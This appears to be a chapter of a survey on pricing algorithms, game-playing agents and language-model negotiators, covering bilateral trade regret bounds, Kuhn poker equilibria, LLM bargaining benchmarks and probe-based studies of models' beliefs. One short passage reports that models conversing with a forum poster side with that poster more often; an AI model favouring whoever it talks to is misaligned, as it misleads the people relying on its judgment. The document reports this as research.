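A broker who sees both the buyer's and the seller's valuations can calculate the surplus every possible price would have produced, and use the price with the best record so far. But if the broker sees only acceptances and refusals, it can't tell how much surplus its own trades produced. A buyer who accepts 50 might have a valuation of 51 or 100. To estimate the average surplus at 50, the broker has to find out how many buyers would also accept 60, 70 and so on, which means trying prices that may be poor.

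Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' algorithm handles this by posting random prices for the first N rounds, which loses at most about N in surplus. The errors in the resulting estimates are proportional to 1/√N and lose about T/√N over the remaining rounds. The two losses are equal when N is T^(2/3), which gives the rate in the table. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. In their hardest case, the broker can find out which of two markets it is in only by posting prices that lose a lot of surplus.

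Without independence, the answers may not contain the necessary information. The two markets below simplify Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' construction. Each row is equally likely.

| Seller's cost | Buyer's valuation in market A | Buyer's valuation in market B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 70 |
| 25 | 95 | 45 |
| 50 | 70 | 95 |

In market A, a price of 40 is best and yields an average surplus of 38, while a price of 60 yields 30. In market B, 60 is best and yields 38, while 40 yields 30. At 40, every buyer accepts and one seller in three refuses in both markets. The broker cannot see that the refusing seller's partner would have paid 70 in market A and 95 in market B. Acceptance rates also match at every other price, because the two markets contain the same sellers and buyers and differ only in who meets whom. The broker therefore cannot identify the best price, and if it guesses wrong, it loses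 about 8 per round indefinitely.

The broker can tell the two markets apart by quoting different prices to the seller and the buyer. If it offers the seller 40 and asks the buyer for 80, a third of the pairs trade in market A and none in market B. This test blocks many good trades, so the broker should use it only to learn. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a broker who can quote two prices has regret of about T^(3/4) even when costs and valuations are correlated, as long as the densities are bounded.

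A different problem arises when the other condition does not hold. Suppose costs are either 0 or x and valuations either x or 100, all equally likely, where x is unknown but close to 50. At a price of exactly x, every pair trades and the average surplus is 50. At any other price close to x, it is about 37.5. The broker learns from refusals whether x is higher or lower, so it gets ever closer, but a near miss loses as much surplus as a larger one. If all amounts are in whole cents, the broker eventually finds x. Correlation seems the more serious problem in practice, since an item's quality often affects both its cost and its value to a buyer.

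*An α-regret analysis of Adversarial Bilateral Trade* (Azar, Fiat and Fusco, 2022) shows that even when the sequence of costs and valuations is arbitrary, the broker can achieve at least half the surplus that the best fixed price would have achieved, on average over a long sequence. The broker needs to know only whether each trade occurred, but it must be able to quote two prices. If it can quote only one price and cannot see the private figures, it cannot guarantee any fixed fraction. Even a broker who sees both figures cannot guarantee more than half.

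A broker who works for profit has an easier problem. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Brüstle, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2026) considers a broker who pays the seller one price, charges the buyer another and keeps the difference. Regret is about T^(2/3) for any sequence, even if the broker sees only whether the trade occurred, because that is enough to calculate its own profit. Small pricing errors also matter less, because paying the seller slightly more and charging the buyer slightly less preserves every trade and costs the broker only the change in the margin.

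An agent that sells its own goods is in the same favourable position, since it knows what it earned from each sale. An agent that tries to do well by both parties usually doesn't know how well it did, because neither party has to reveal how much the deal was worth to them.

### Equilibrium play in poker

Regret bounds of this kind describe averages over many rounds. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent can have a guarantee from the first round. Every finite game of this type has a *value*, the average result that each side can secure whatever the other does. An agent can secure it by playing an equilibrium strategy, which doesn't require a model of the particular opponent.

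The original version of Kuhn poker is small enough to show how. It uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive a card. The first player either bets another chip or checks, which means passing without betting. After a bet, the second player can fold, which concedes the pot, or call, which means matching the bet and comparing cards. After a check, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins, or can bet, and the first player must then fold or call. Garrido-Merchán counts 64 complete plans for each player and calculates a value of −1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player.

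The second player can secure the corresponding gain of 1/18 as follows:

- With a king, always bet or call.
- With a queen, check when possible and call a bet one time in three.
- With a jack, fold to any bet, but after a check, bluff by betting one time in three.

Against this strategy, the first player's sensible options have these average results, in chips:

| First player's card | Check, then fold to a bet | Check, then call a bet | Bet |
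|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | – | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| King | – | 7/6 | 7/6 |

The first player's best results with the three cards are −1, −1/3 and 7/6, which average −1/18. The first player cannot do better than this on average, no matter how often they bluff or how skilled they are.

The guarantee depends on the bluffing rate. Suppose the first player has a queen, checks and faces a bet. The second player always bets a king but bets a jack only one time in three, so by Bayes' rule there is a 25% chance that the second player's card is a jack. Calling risks one chip to win three, so it breaks even at exactly that probability. The first player could profit by always calling if the second player bluffed more often, or by always folding if the second player bluffed less often.

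Playing this safely can mean missing gains against an opponent who makes mistakes. Suppose the first player bets every jack and every king. A second player who holds a queen and knows this should always call, which breaks even on average. The equilibrium strategy calls only a third of the time and loses an average of two-thirds of a chip in those hands. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that tries to collect such gains by learning from patterns in its opponent's play. To do so, it needs a model of the opponent, and acting on that model is risky. If the first player stops bluffing, a second player who always calls with a queen loses two chips each time instead of the one lost by folding.

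### Beliefs about hidden cards and pieces

Kuhn poker also shows why a program cannot choose its move from its own card alone. A player's bets with a king are called more often if that player sometimes bets with a jack. The best move with one hand therefore depends on how the player would act with other hands and what the opponent infers from that. Poker programs account for this by tracking the probability of every hand each player might hold, given the public betting and the strategies in use.

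In Texas hold'em, a player has 1,326 possible starting hands, so a program can list them all. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta came very close to solving a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many for a program to list.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a Stratego program called Ataraxos that samples from its belief instead. It chooses a move in four steps:

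1. A neural network, trained on games that the program played against itself, generates plausible sets of identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each set, the program plays out its candidate moves, with its own strategy moving for both sides.
3. It averages the estimated results for each candidate.
4. It shifts its usual move probabilities toward the better candidates and picks a move at random from the adjusted probabilities.

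Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train, beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play and had 20 games over three weeks to find a weakness.

The belief in step 1 covers the opponent's pieces but not what kind of player the opponent is. Ataraxos interprets every move as if its opponent played the way Ataraxos does, which is certainly wrong for a human. Its results against Niemeijer suggest that a strong strategy can work despite this error. However, nobody has proved that the strategy secures the value of a game this large, so the evidence comes from matches rather than a calculation like the one for Kuhn poker.

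*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a similar result in a real-time strategy game where players see only part of the map. The program also trained against itself, with wins and losses as its only reward, for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to bargaining

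In poker, the worst opponent is one who plays well, so preparing for the worst also prepares a player for a sensible opponent. In bargaining, however, the worst counterparty refuses every offer. The most a seller can guarantee against every buyer is therefore zero, which it could get without bargaining. Refusing everything also gains the buyer nothing, so a seller who prepares mainly for such a buyer wastes its effort.

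Equilibrium strategies are also not interchangeable in bargaining. In a zero-sum game they all secure the same value, so it does not matter which one each side picks. Suppose an item costs the seller 20 and is worth 100 to the buyer. A seller who insists on 90 and a buyer who accepts up to 90 are in equilibrium, and so are a seller who insists on 40 and a buyer who accepts up to 40. If the first seller meets the second buyer, both follow an equilibrium strategy but there is no deal. One mismatch that Garrido-Merchán lists between game theory and machine learning is that equilibrium is an inadequate learning target outside zero-sum games.

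A third difference is what the players know. Poker players can work out from the deck how likely each card is, and they know that the opponent wants their chips. A seller has no comparable way to learn how buyers' valuations or patience are distributed. Self-play doesn't provide this information either, because it teaches a program what to expect from copies of itself. The equilibrium agents in Kraus's review had a similar problem with people, because they assumed that opponents were perfectly rational.

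### Price negotiations among five language models

Language models bargain without any such guarantee, and Bergemann and colleagues measured how well they do. The five models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. Reservation prices were private, but both sides could look up the item's past prices. In 200 of the listings, the seller's reservation price was above the buyer's, so the right outcome was no deal.

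The seller posted an asking price, and the two sides took turns for up to ten rounds. The models made binding offers through a separate command, so a price in a chat message could not accidentally count as an offer. All the models received the same instructions, including advice to open aggressively and make progressively smaller concessions.

For listings where a deal was possible, the results were as follows. The surplus shares cover completed deals only.

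| Model | Share of surplus as seller | Deals as seller | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 96% | 47% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% | 45% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 95% | 34% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 92% | 35% | 94% |

Although it demanded more, o3 had both the largest shares and the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest pace of any seller. With a reservation price of 100, its first three prices would be roughly 304, 192 and 141, so its second would be close to the other models' first. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model.

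Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It got the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals, so conceding quickly did not help it reach agreement. Its share rose from 17% on the cheapest fifth of items to 30% on the most expensive fifth, while o3's share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50% across the same price range.

These are correlations across five models, and the link between high demands and frequent deals comes mostly from o3. The second-best seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the expected trade-off: it held out longer and had the lowest deal rate of the five. o3 may also be better at arithmetic and planning, so its results can't be attributed to its opening prices alone. Newer models have since replaced all five.

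As a seller, o3 took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% from a copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's approach as a form of price discrimination, in which the seller discovers through successive offers what each buyer will pay. But a seller that infers nothing about buyers and lowers its price along the same path with everyone will also sell at different prices, because some buyers accept earlier than others. In PrefBench, another negotiation test, a simple concession rule beat language models. A fixed path of price cuts works less well against buyers who anticipate the next cut, like the forward-looking buyer in the two-offer example.

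Hard bargaining also hurt the other side. When no worthwhile deal existed, models rarely accepted a loss as buyers, but sellers facing o3 did so in 5% of negotiations. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 11.5%. When o3 faced itself, no seller accepted a loss.

### A conflict between two kinds of training

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to bargain better. In the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the models learned to imitate negotiations DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. In the second, *reinforcement learning*, they bargained against GPT-4.1. For each item and pair of limits, the training system ran eight negotiations and adjusted the model toward behaviour that scored above the average of the eight.

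Imitation raised the models' share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points, but they mostly closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but erased the gain in surplus share. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the 14B model closed deals in 97% of negotiations before training, 49% after imitation and 99% after reinforcement learning. Its share of the surplus was 39% before training and 40% at the end.

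The middle stage did not clearly improve this model. It reached deals in only 49% of negotiations, and no trained seller's average share exceeded 68% in any price range, so it captured at most about a third of the available surplus, compared with 38% before training. The 8B model gained more from imitation. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, it increased its share from 22% to 41% and its deal rate from 54% to 70%, probably because it had been too weak to negotiate coherently before.

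Bergemann and colleagues trace the conflict to the reward in the second stage. A model that made a deal earned points in proportion to its share of the surplus. It earned none on this measure for walking away or for making a deal below its own limit, so a sensible refusal and a loss-making sale scored the same. When no worthwhile deal existed and the counterparty was o3-mini, which the models had not met in training, the 8B seller accepted a loss in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's rate was at or below 0.25% at every stage. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for loss-making deals and a wider range of training opponents, but have not yet tested either.

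## How accurately language models infer hidden traits

A negotiation agent that earns too little may have misjudged the buyer, or it may have judged the buyer correctly but chosen a poor price. Deal rates and surplus shares do not distinguish these failures, so researchers have also tried to measure what a language model believes about the hidden variable. Most study simpler variables than a buyer's valuation and patience, such as a traveller's taste in flights or an opponent's card, which lets them calculate the correct belief and compare the model's with it.

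### Three measures of belief

In this research, a language model has a belief about a hidden variable if researchers can recover a probability distribution over that variable from the model. The model does not store these probabilities in a list that researchers can look up, so they recover them in three other ways, which often give different results.

A *stated belief* is the answer a model gives when asked what it believes. Researchers can ask the model for numbers, or they can read the probability it assigns to each possible answer. A stated belief can miss information that affects the model's choices but not its answers. It can also sound plausible but have little to do with how the model chooses.

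A *decoded belief* comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. A *linear probe* takes weighted sums of these numbers and converts them into probabilities. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the hidden variable, then test the probe on new examples. The probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form and find information that the model never uses.

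An *implied belief* is a belief that would make the model's choices reasonable. Different beliefs can lead to the same choice. For example, if a seller can make one offer to a buyer who values the item at either 100 or 60, the best price is 60 whenever the probability of 100 is below 60%. A seller who asks for 60 might therefore believe that probability is 5% or 55%. A model may also have an accurate belief but choose badly, in which case the implied belief is not the one it holds.

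### A traveller's taste in flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models learn a person's preferences from repeated choices. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, who then reveals which flight they prefer. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature and picks the flight with the highest score:

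score = Σ weight × feature value

This gives 624 possible travellers, excluding the one who cares about nothing. A single choice rarely identifies the traveller. Someone who picks a cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one may want to save money or may enjoy long flights. A later choice between two flights that differ only in duration would show which.

Qiu and colleagues compared the models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 travellers as equally likely, rules out those who would have chosen differently, and recommends a flight based on the average weights of the rest. After each round, the models and the program each made recommendations for 100 new sets of flights, without feedback. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

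The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the eight language models barely improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and GPT-4.1 mini from 40% to 42%. The best, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. Human volunteers, who played with 48 of the travellers, went from 39% to 47%. Gemma 2 9B did no better with 30 rounds than with five, or when instructed to reason step by step.

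Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models further on example conversations. In one version, the examples contained the flight the traveller actually chose. In the other, they contained the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. The table gives accuracy after one round and after five.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
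|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses were better training material than the correct answers. In the first round, the available evidence was not enough to determine the correct answer, so a model that imitates that answer learns little about what the evidence supports. The Assistant's guesses depend only on that evidence.

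The training carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% in an online shop with real products. A version trained on the shop itself reached 84% there.

### Preferences stated and preferences used

Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated the recommendations those ratings implied. The calculated recommendations often differed in final accuracy from the ones the models made themselves.

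| | Own recommendations | Calculated from stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 37% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 68% | 36% |

The first three models stated the traveller's preferences more accurately than they acted on them. Using the preferences was a separate problem. Even when Qiu and colleagues gave the untrained Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the traveller, only 38% of its recommendations were right. The trained Qwen, by contrast, had learned to recommend flights quite well, but the preferences it stated were hardly better than guesses, so someone who tested it only by asking what the traveller wanted would conclude that it had learned nothing.

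Models also start with assumptions about what people want. Google Research's article about the study, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemini 1.5 Pro's stated beliefs before any interaction favoured cheap, short and early flights. Such assumptions help with typical customers but make inferences about unusual ones worse. When 500 human volunteers took the traveller's role, the untrained models did well from the start but did not improve as they saw more choices.

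The trained models did improve with these volunteers and even outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. People's choices did not always match their stated preferences, which lowered accuracy for all the models. The Bayesian Assistant probably lost more accuracy because it makes no allowance for mistakes, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the right answer. However, only some of the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant did better with these volunteers than their untrained versions.

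### How Bayesian the trained models are

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without forming similar beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined Qiu and colleagues' models for this, concentrating on Gemma, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. They asked whether each model acts like a Bayesian, represents the right beliefs, uses those beliefs, and correctly turns them into a recommendation.

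The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with it on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-trained model.

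Linear probes could decode beliefs about the traveller from the middle layers of both trained models, but almost none from the untrained model. The Bayesian-trained model's beliefs were closer to the correct ones than the other trained model's.

To test whether the models use these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 examples in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as a dislike of high prices. They then blended this average into the model's activations at 33 positions in the text and across eight layers. A model that uses its belief should change its recommendation when the new belief calls for a different one and keep it otherwise. The Bayesian-trained model did so 77% of the time, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. The answer-trained model did so 52% of the time, close to chance.

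The same change had no effect in the upper layers, where probes could still decode the belief even though it no longer influenced the choice.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also calculated the best recommendations from each model's decoded beliefs. For the Bayesian-trained model, these agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own recommendations, so the model was already using its beliefs about as well as possible. For the answer-trained model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its activations contained useful information that its recommendations did not reflect. Moving the better beliefs into the answer-trained model raised its score on the intervention test from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%. Training on the Bayesian Assistant therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how it uses them.

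Unlike the Bayesian Assistant, the Bayesian-trained model probably does not update its belief round by round. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted the flow of information in the model in two ways. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when the model could only pass a belief from one round to the next, and to 68% when it could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once. Both restrictions disrupted the model, so these results are weak evidence about how it normally works.

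### Decoded beliefs in three games

Sobotka and colleagues compared stated and decoded beliefs in games against opponents. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose developers have released the weights, so that researchers can read the activations. Besides the enlarged Kuhn poker, they used two other games:

- *Repeated games with two actions.* Two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table of payoffs determines what each earns. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from up to 30 rounds of play.
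- *The Chameleon.* Four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each gives a one-word clue, and then all vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping detection or by guessing the word.

Across these games, the models had to infer five things: the opponent's probability of playing A, the equilibrium strategies of a game, an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for all but the secret word. For that, Sobotka and colleagues could not use an ordinary linear probe, so they compared the activations with the model's own representations of the words. This cruder method may explain the exception.

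The probes had one advantage in this comparison. For the repeated games, each probe was trained on about 2,600 games with known answers, while the models had no such training in stating their beliefs. A probe could therefore gain accuracy by correcting a consistent bias.

Training on examples does not fully explain the probe's accuracy, though. Sobotka and colleagues gave a linear predictor the same examples, but with only the written record of the game and not the activations of Llama 3.1 70B. It nearly matched the probe in estimating the opponent's probability of playing A, which is close to a simple count. It did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was. A weighted sum of the raw record cannot recover those quantities, so the model must have done some of the computation.

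Both decoded and stated beliefs became less accurate when the models had to combine several steps. In the simplest version, the opponent was one of two types with different stated probabilities of playing A, and the larger models' accuracy was above 75%. When these probabilities also depended on whether a round was "red" or "blue", accuracy fell below 65%. When the models saw only each type's payoffs and had to work out how that type would play, accuracy was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing.

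Models did not always need to know the opponent's type to choose well. In a related test that stated the payoffs in every version, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best action 94% of the time in the hardest version, even though its belief about the type was least accurate there. It may have responded directly to the opponent's earlier actions.

### How far beliefs move with new evidence

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested the size of belief updates with a biased coin. The model sees 100 flips one at a time and predicts the next flip after each. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after t flips with h heads is

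(1 + h) ÷ (2 + t)

After eight flips with two heads, for example, the estimated chance of heads is 3/10. Samanta and colleagues tested seven models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models frequently moved too far toward 0% or 100%.

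The measurement method may partly explain the overshooting. Samanta and colleagues used the probability the model gave to the answer "heads" as its estimate. But the best single prediction for a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time is always "tails", so a model that had the right belief and gave the best prediction would look overconfident.

Sobotka and colleagues measured how well each change in belief matches the evidence behind it. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another 63% of the time. When the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the first type should shrink by a factor of 0.28 ÷ 0.63, or 0.44, whatever they were before. For many games, Sobotka and colleagues computed the correlation between

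log(new odds ÷ old odds)

and the logarithm of the correct factor. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's updates are exactly proportional to the correct ones.

For decoded beliefs, this correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the repeated games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. In the repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B's early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. Stated beliefs started out less coherent than decoded ones and also got worse. A seller agent with this pattern would react less to a late refusal than to an equally informative early one.

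This result is compatible with the overshooting in BayesBench because the coin test measures how far an estimate is from the correct value, while the correlation measures how the estimate responds to each new observation.

Some observations were also easier to decode from the models than others. In round 15 of the repeated games, probes learned to recover the opponent's first and latest actions from Llama 3.1 70B much faster than actions from the middle rounds. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and defecting in between. They did not test this, and information that is easier to decode does not necessarily influence the model's choice more.

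### User types and ways of speaking

Another part of BayesBench resembles a seller trying to work out a buyer's type. Samanta and colleagues derived four types of film viewer from real ratings and gave the model each type's average rating for every film. The model then saw 50 ratings by one viewer and had to infer that viewer's type and predict their rating of another film. Neutral labels replaced titles and genres, so the model could not rely on what it knew about the films.

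Larger models identified the viewer's type more accurately, but they did not reliably predict the new rating more accurately. Predictions sometimes improved when the model was asked to assume that the viewer belonged to the type it considered most likely. The correct answer used for comparison relies on each type's full range of ratings, not just the averages, so even an ideal reasoner with the model's information would fall somewhat short of it.

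A test of language models in a medical setting has an ambiguity like the one between a buyer who is willing to wait and a buyer with a low valuation. A patient who reports the worst pain ever may have a serious condition or may be exaggerating, so the model has to judge both how the patient tends to speak and how urgent the case is. Larger models recognised the way of speaking more reliably, but models tended to rate moderately urgent cases too close to the extremes. Models also judged urgency less well when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same evidence.

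Taking part in the conversation introduced a different bias in a test based on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Models that talked with the poster were more likely to side with the poster than models that only read the same account. An agent that both talks to a counterparty and judges what they say may have the same bias.

### From beliefs to actions

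In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated how much the models would have earned by choosing the best action given their decoded beliefs. Doing so would have raised expected payoffs in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's own play closed 34% of the gap between random choice and perfect play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed about 96% of the remaining gap.

The 95% figure is a poor guide to the size of the gain. It counts any improvement over the model's mix of probabilities, so a model falls short if it gives the worse action even a small chance. But the gap remained when Sobotka and colleagues looked only at the model's most likely action.

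Some of the gap comes from failing to compare payoffs rather than failing to use beliefs. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In an example from the instructions given to the models, B earns more than A whether the opponent plays A (9.6 instead of 4.2) or B (7.9 instead of 4.4). A better belief about the opponent would not help a model that chooses A here.

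Some of the errors came from a bias toward the label A. Llama 3.1 70B often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best action, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The bias persisted even when the instructions listed B first. Stating the decoded belief in the instructions reduced the bias and strongly affected the models' choices, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs.

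The main objection to this work is that a probe may decode something the model does not use. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by pushing the activations toward a particular belief. In around 70% of trials in the repeated games, this moved the models' choices closer to those they make when that belief is true, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the figure was only about 50%. The decoded beliefs therefore influence choices weakly at best.

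Sobotka and colleagues reply that their payoff comparison does not require the model to use the decoded belief. When the model chose, the information was present in a form that later parts of the network could easily read, but the model earned less than that information allowed. They found the same kind of gap for the model's stated beliefs, which can be measured without a probe.

This seems to show that the models could have played better with the information they had. It does not show that they inferred something about the opponent and then ignored it, because the decoded information may never have been part of how they choose. In both cases, the practical remedy may be to have a separate program calculate the best action from the belief, as Qiu and colleagues did when they turned stated preferences into better recommendations.

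### Finding hidden preferences by asking

An assistant can often ask about a hidden variable instead of waiting for evidence. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* with three tasks: playing 20 Questions, answering a personal question, and summarising a text to a user's taste. In the last two, a simulated user has up to three preferences and answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. The assistant asks one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and writes a new answer or summary after each. It succeeds as soon as a judge finds that its output satisfies every preference.

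The assistants were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all small models that newer ones have replaced. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. Tsaknakis and colleagues report overall success rates of 32% to 98%, but also rates as low as 20% for some topics. When the user had three preferences, all four assistants succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions, but only 20–50% on shopping questions.

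An assistant can succeed without discovering the preferences. The judge checks every attempt, so the assistant may satisfy a preference by luck, and a sensible general answer may already satisfy some preferences.

The order of questions mattered, as it did for BED-LLM. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then the kind of restaurant, and learned of the preference from its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen began with detailed questions about regional dishes and festivals, and did not ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

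Many failures came after the assistant had learned the preference. The most common errors were contradicting or neglecting a known preference later in the conversation, and applying it only partly in the answer. These errors resemble the gap between beliefs and actions in the games, although here the user had stated the hidden information.

When users could also comment on drafts in a variant of the summary task, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 80% to 100% for news articles and from 64% to 100% for patents. These users both revealed their preferences and corrected the assistant's mistakes, so it is unclear which helped more.

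### Tests of newer models

Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether their training would help larger models or models trained to reason before answering. Sobotka and colleagues provide some evidence on newer models by repeating part of their study with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, and GPT-5.4 mini, which did not. They could measure only the models' stated beliefs and choices, because the companies do not give outsiders access to the models' activations.

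The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test. They also did better when the opponent's behaviour depended on the colour of the round, probably because they could use the extra evidence without losing track of the steps. Their updates still became less coherent over the rounds, but more slowly than the other models' did. They mostly had no preference between letters, whereas GPT-5.4 mini leaned toward B.

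GPT-5.4 mini nearly eliminated the gap between beliefs and actions in games with two actions. Choosing the best action given its stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of those games. The improvement was weaker in games with three actions, where the figure was 28.1%. It may be weaker still for a seller setting a price, who has far more than three options.

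## Whether agents gain from what they know

A negotiator who knows more about the other side would seem bound to get a better deal. This is true of an ideal decision maker who faces someone whose behaviour is fixed. Let θ be the counterparty's type and u(a, θ) what the agent earns from an action a. Then

average over θ of [max over a of u(a, θ)] ≥ max over a of [average over θ of u(a, θ)]

An agent that learns the other party's type before it acts earns at least as much on average as one that must choose a single action for all types, because it can always do what it would have done without the information. For example, a seller might earn 80 on average if it knows each buyer's valuation and 60 if it doesn't.

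The argument holds only if the agent chooses the best action given what it knows, which a language model may not do. The counterparty must also behave the same way whether or not the agent is informed, and this can fail even when everyone is rational. Suppose buyers must spend 10 on a trip to a shop before they learn whether an item is worth 100 or 60 to them, with equal chances. A seller who can't see a buyer's valuation charges 60, so buyers gain 20 on average from the purchase and make the trip. A seller who could see it would charge each buyer their full valuation. Buyers who expect this stay at home, so the seller earns nothing.

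### Priorities in a car sale

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models gain from knowing a counterparty's priorities. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten contract terms, including price, delivery date, model and warranty. Each side had private weights for these terms, and its utility ran from 0 for the worst contract it could sign to 1 for its ideal one. An informed agent received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

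| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The evidence is stronger for the buyer's gain, which is more than three times its standard error, than for the seller's loss, which is less than twice its standard error. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

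The utilities appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as 0, neither side gained when the seller was informed. The buyer's average was almost unchanged, at about 0.56, and the seller's fell from 0.39 to 0.31. The higher failure rate with an informed seller may be chance, since DeepSeek-R1 failed about equally often in both conditions.

The informed agents had clear instructions to exploit what they knew. Their prompt described the other side's critical items as leverage and advised them to offer just enough for it to accept. However, both sides were also told that making a deal was important, which may have encouraged sellers to give way.

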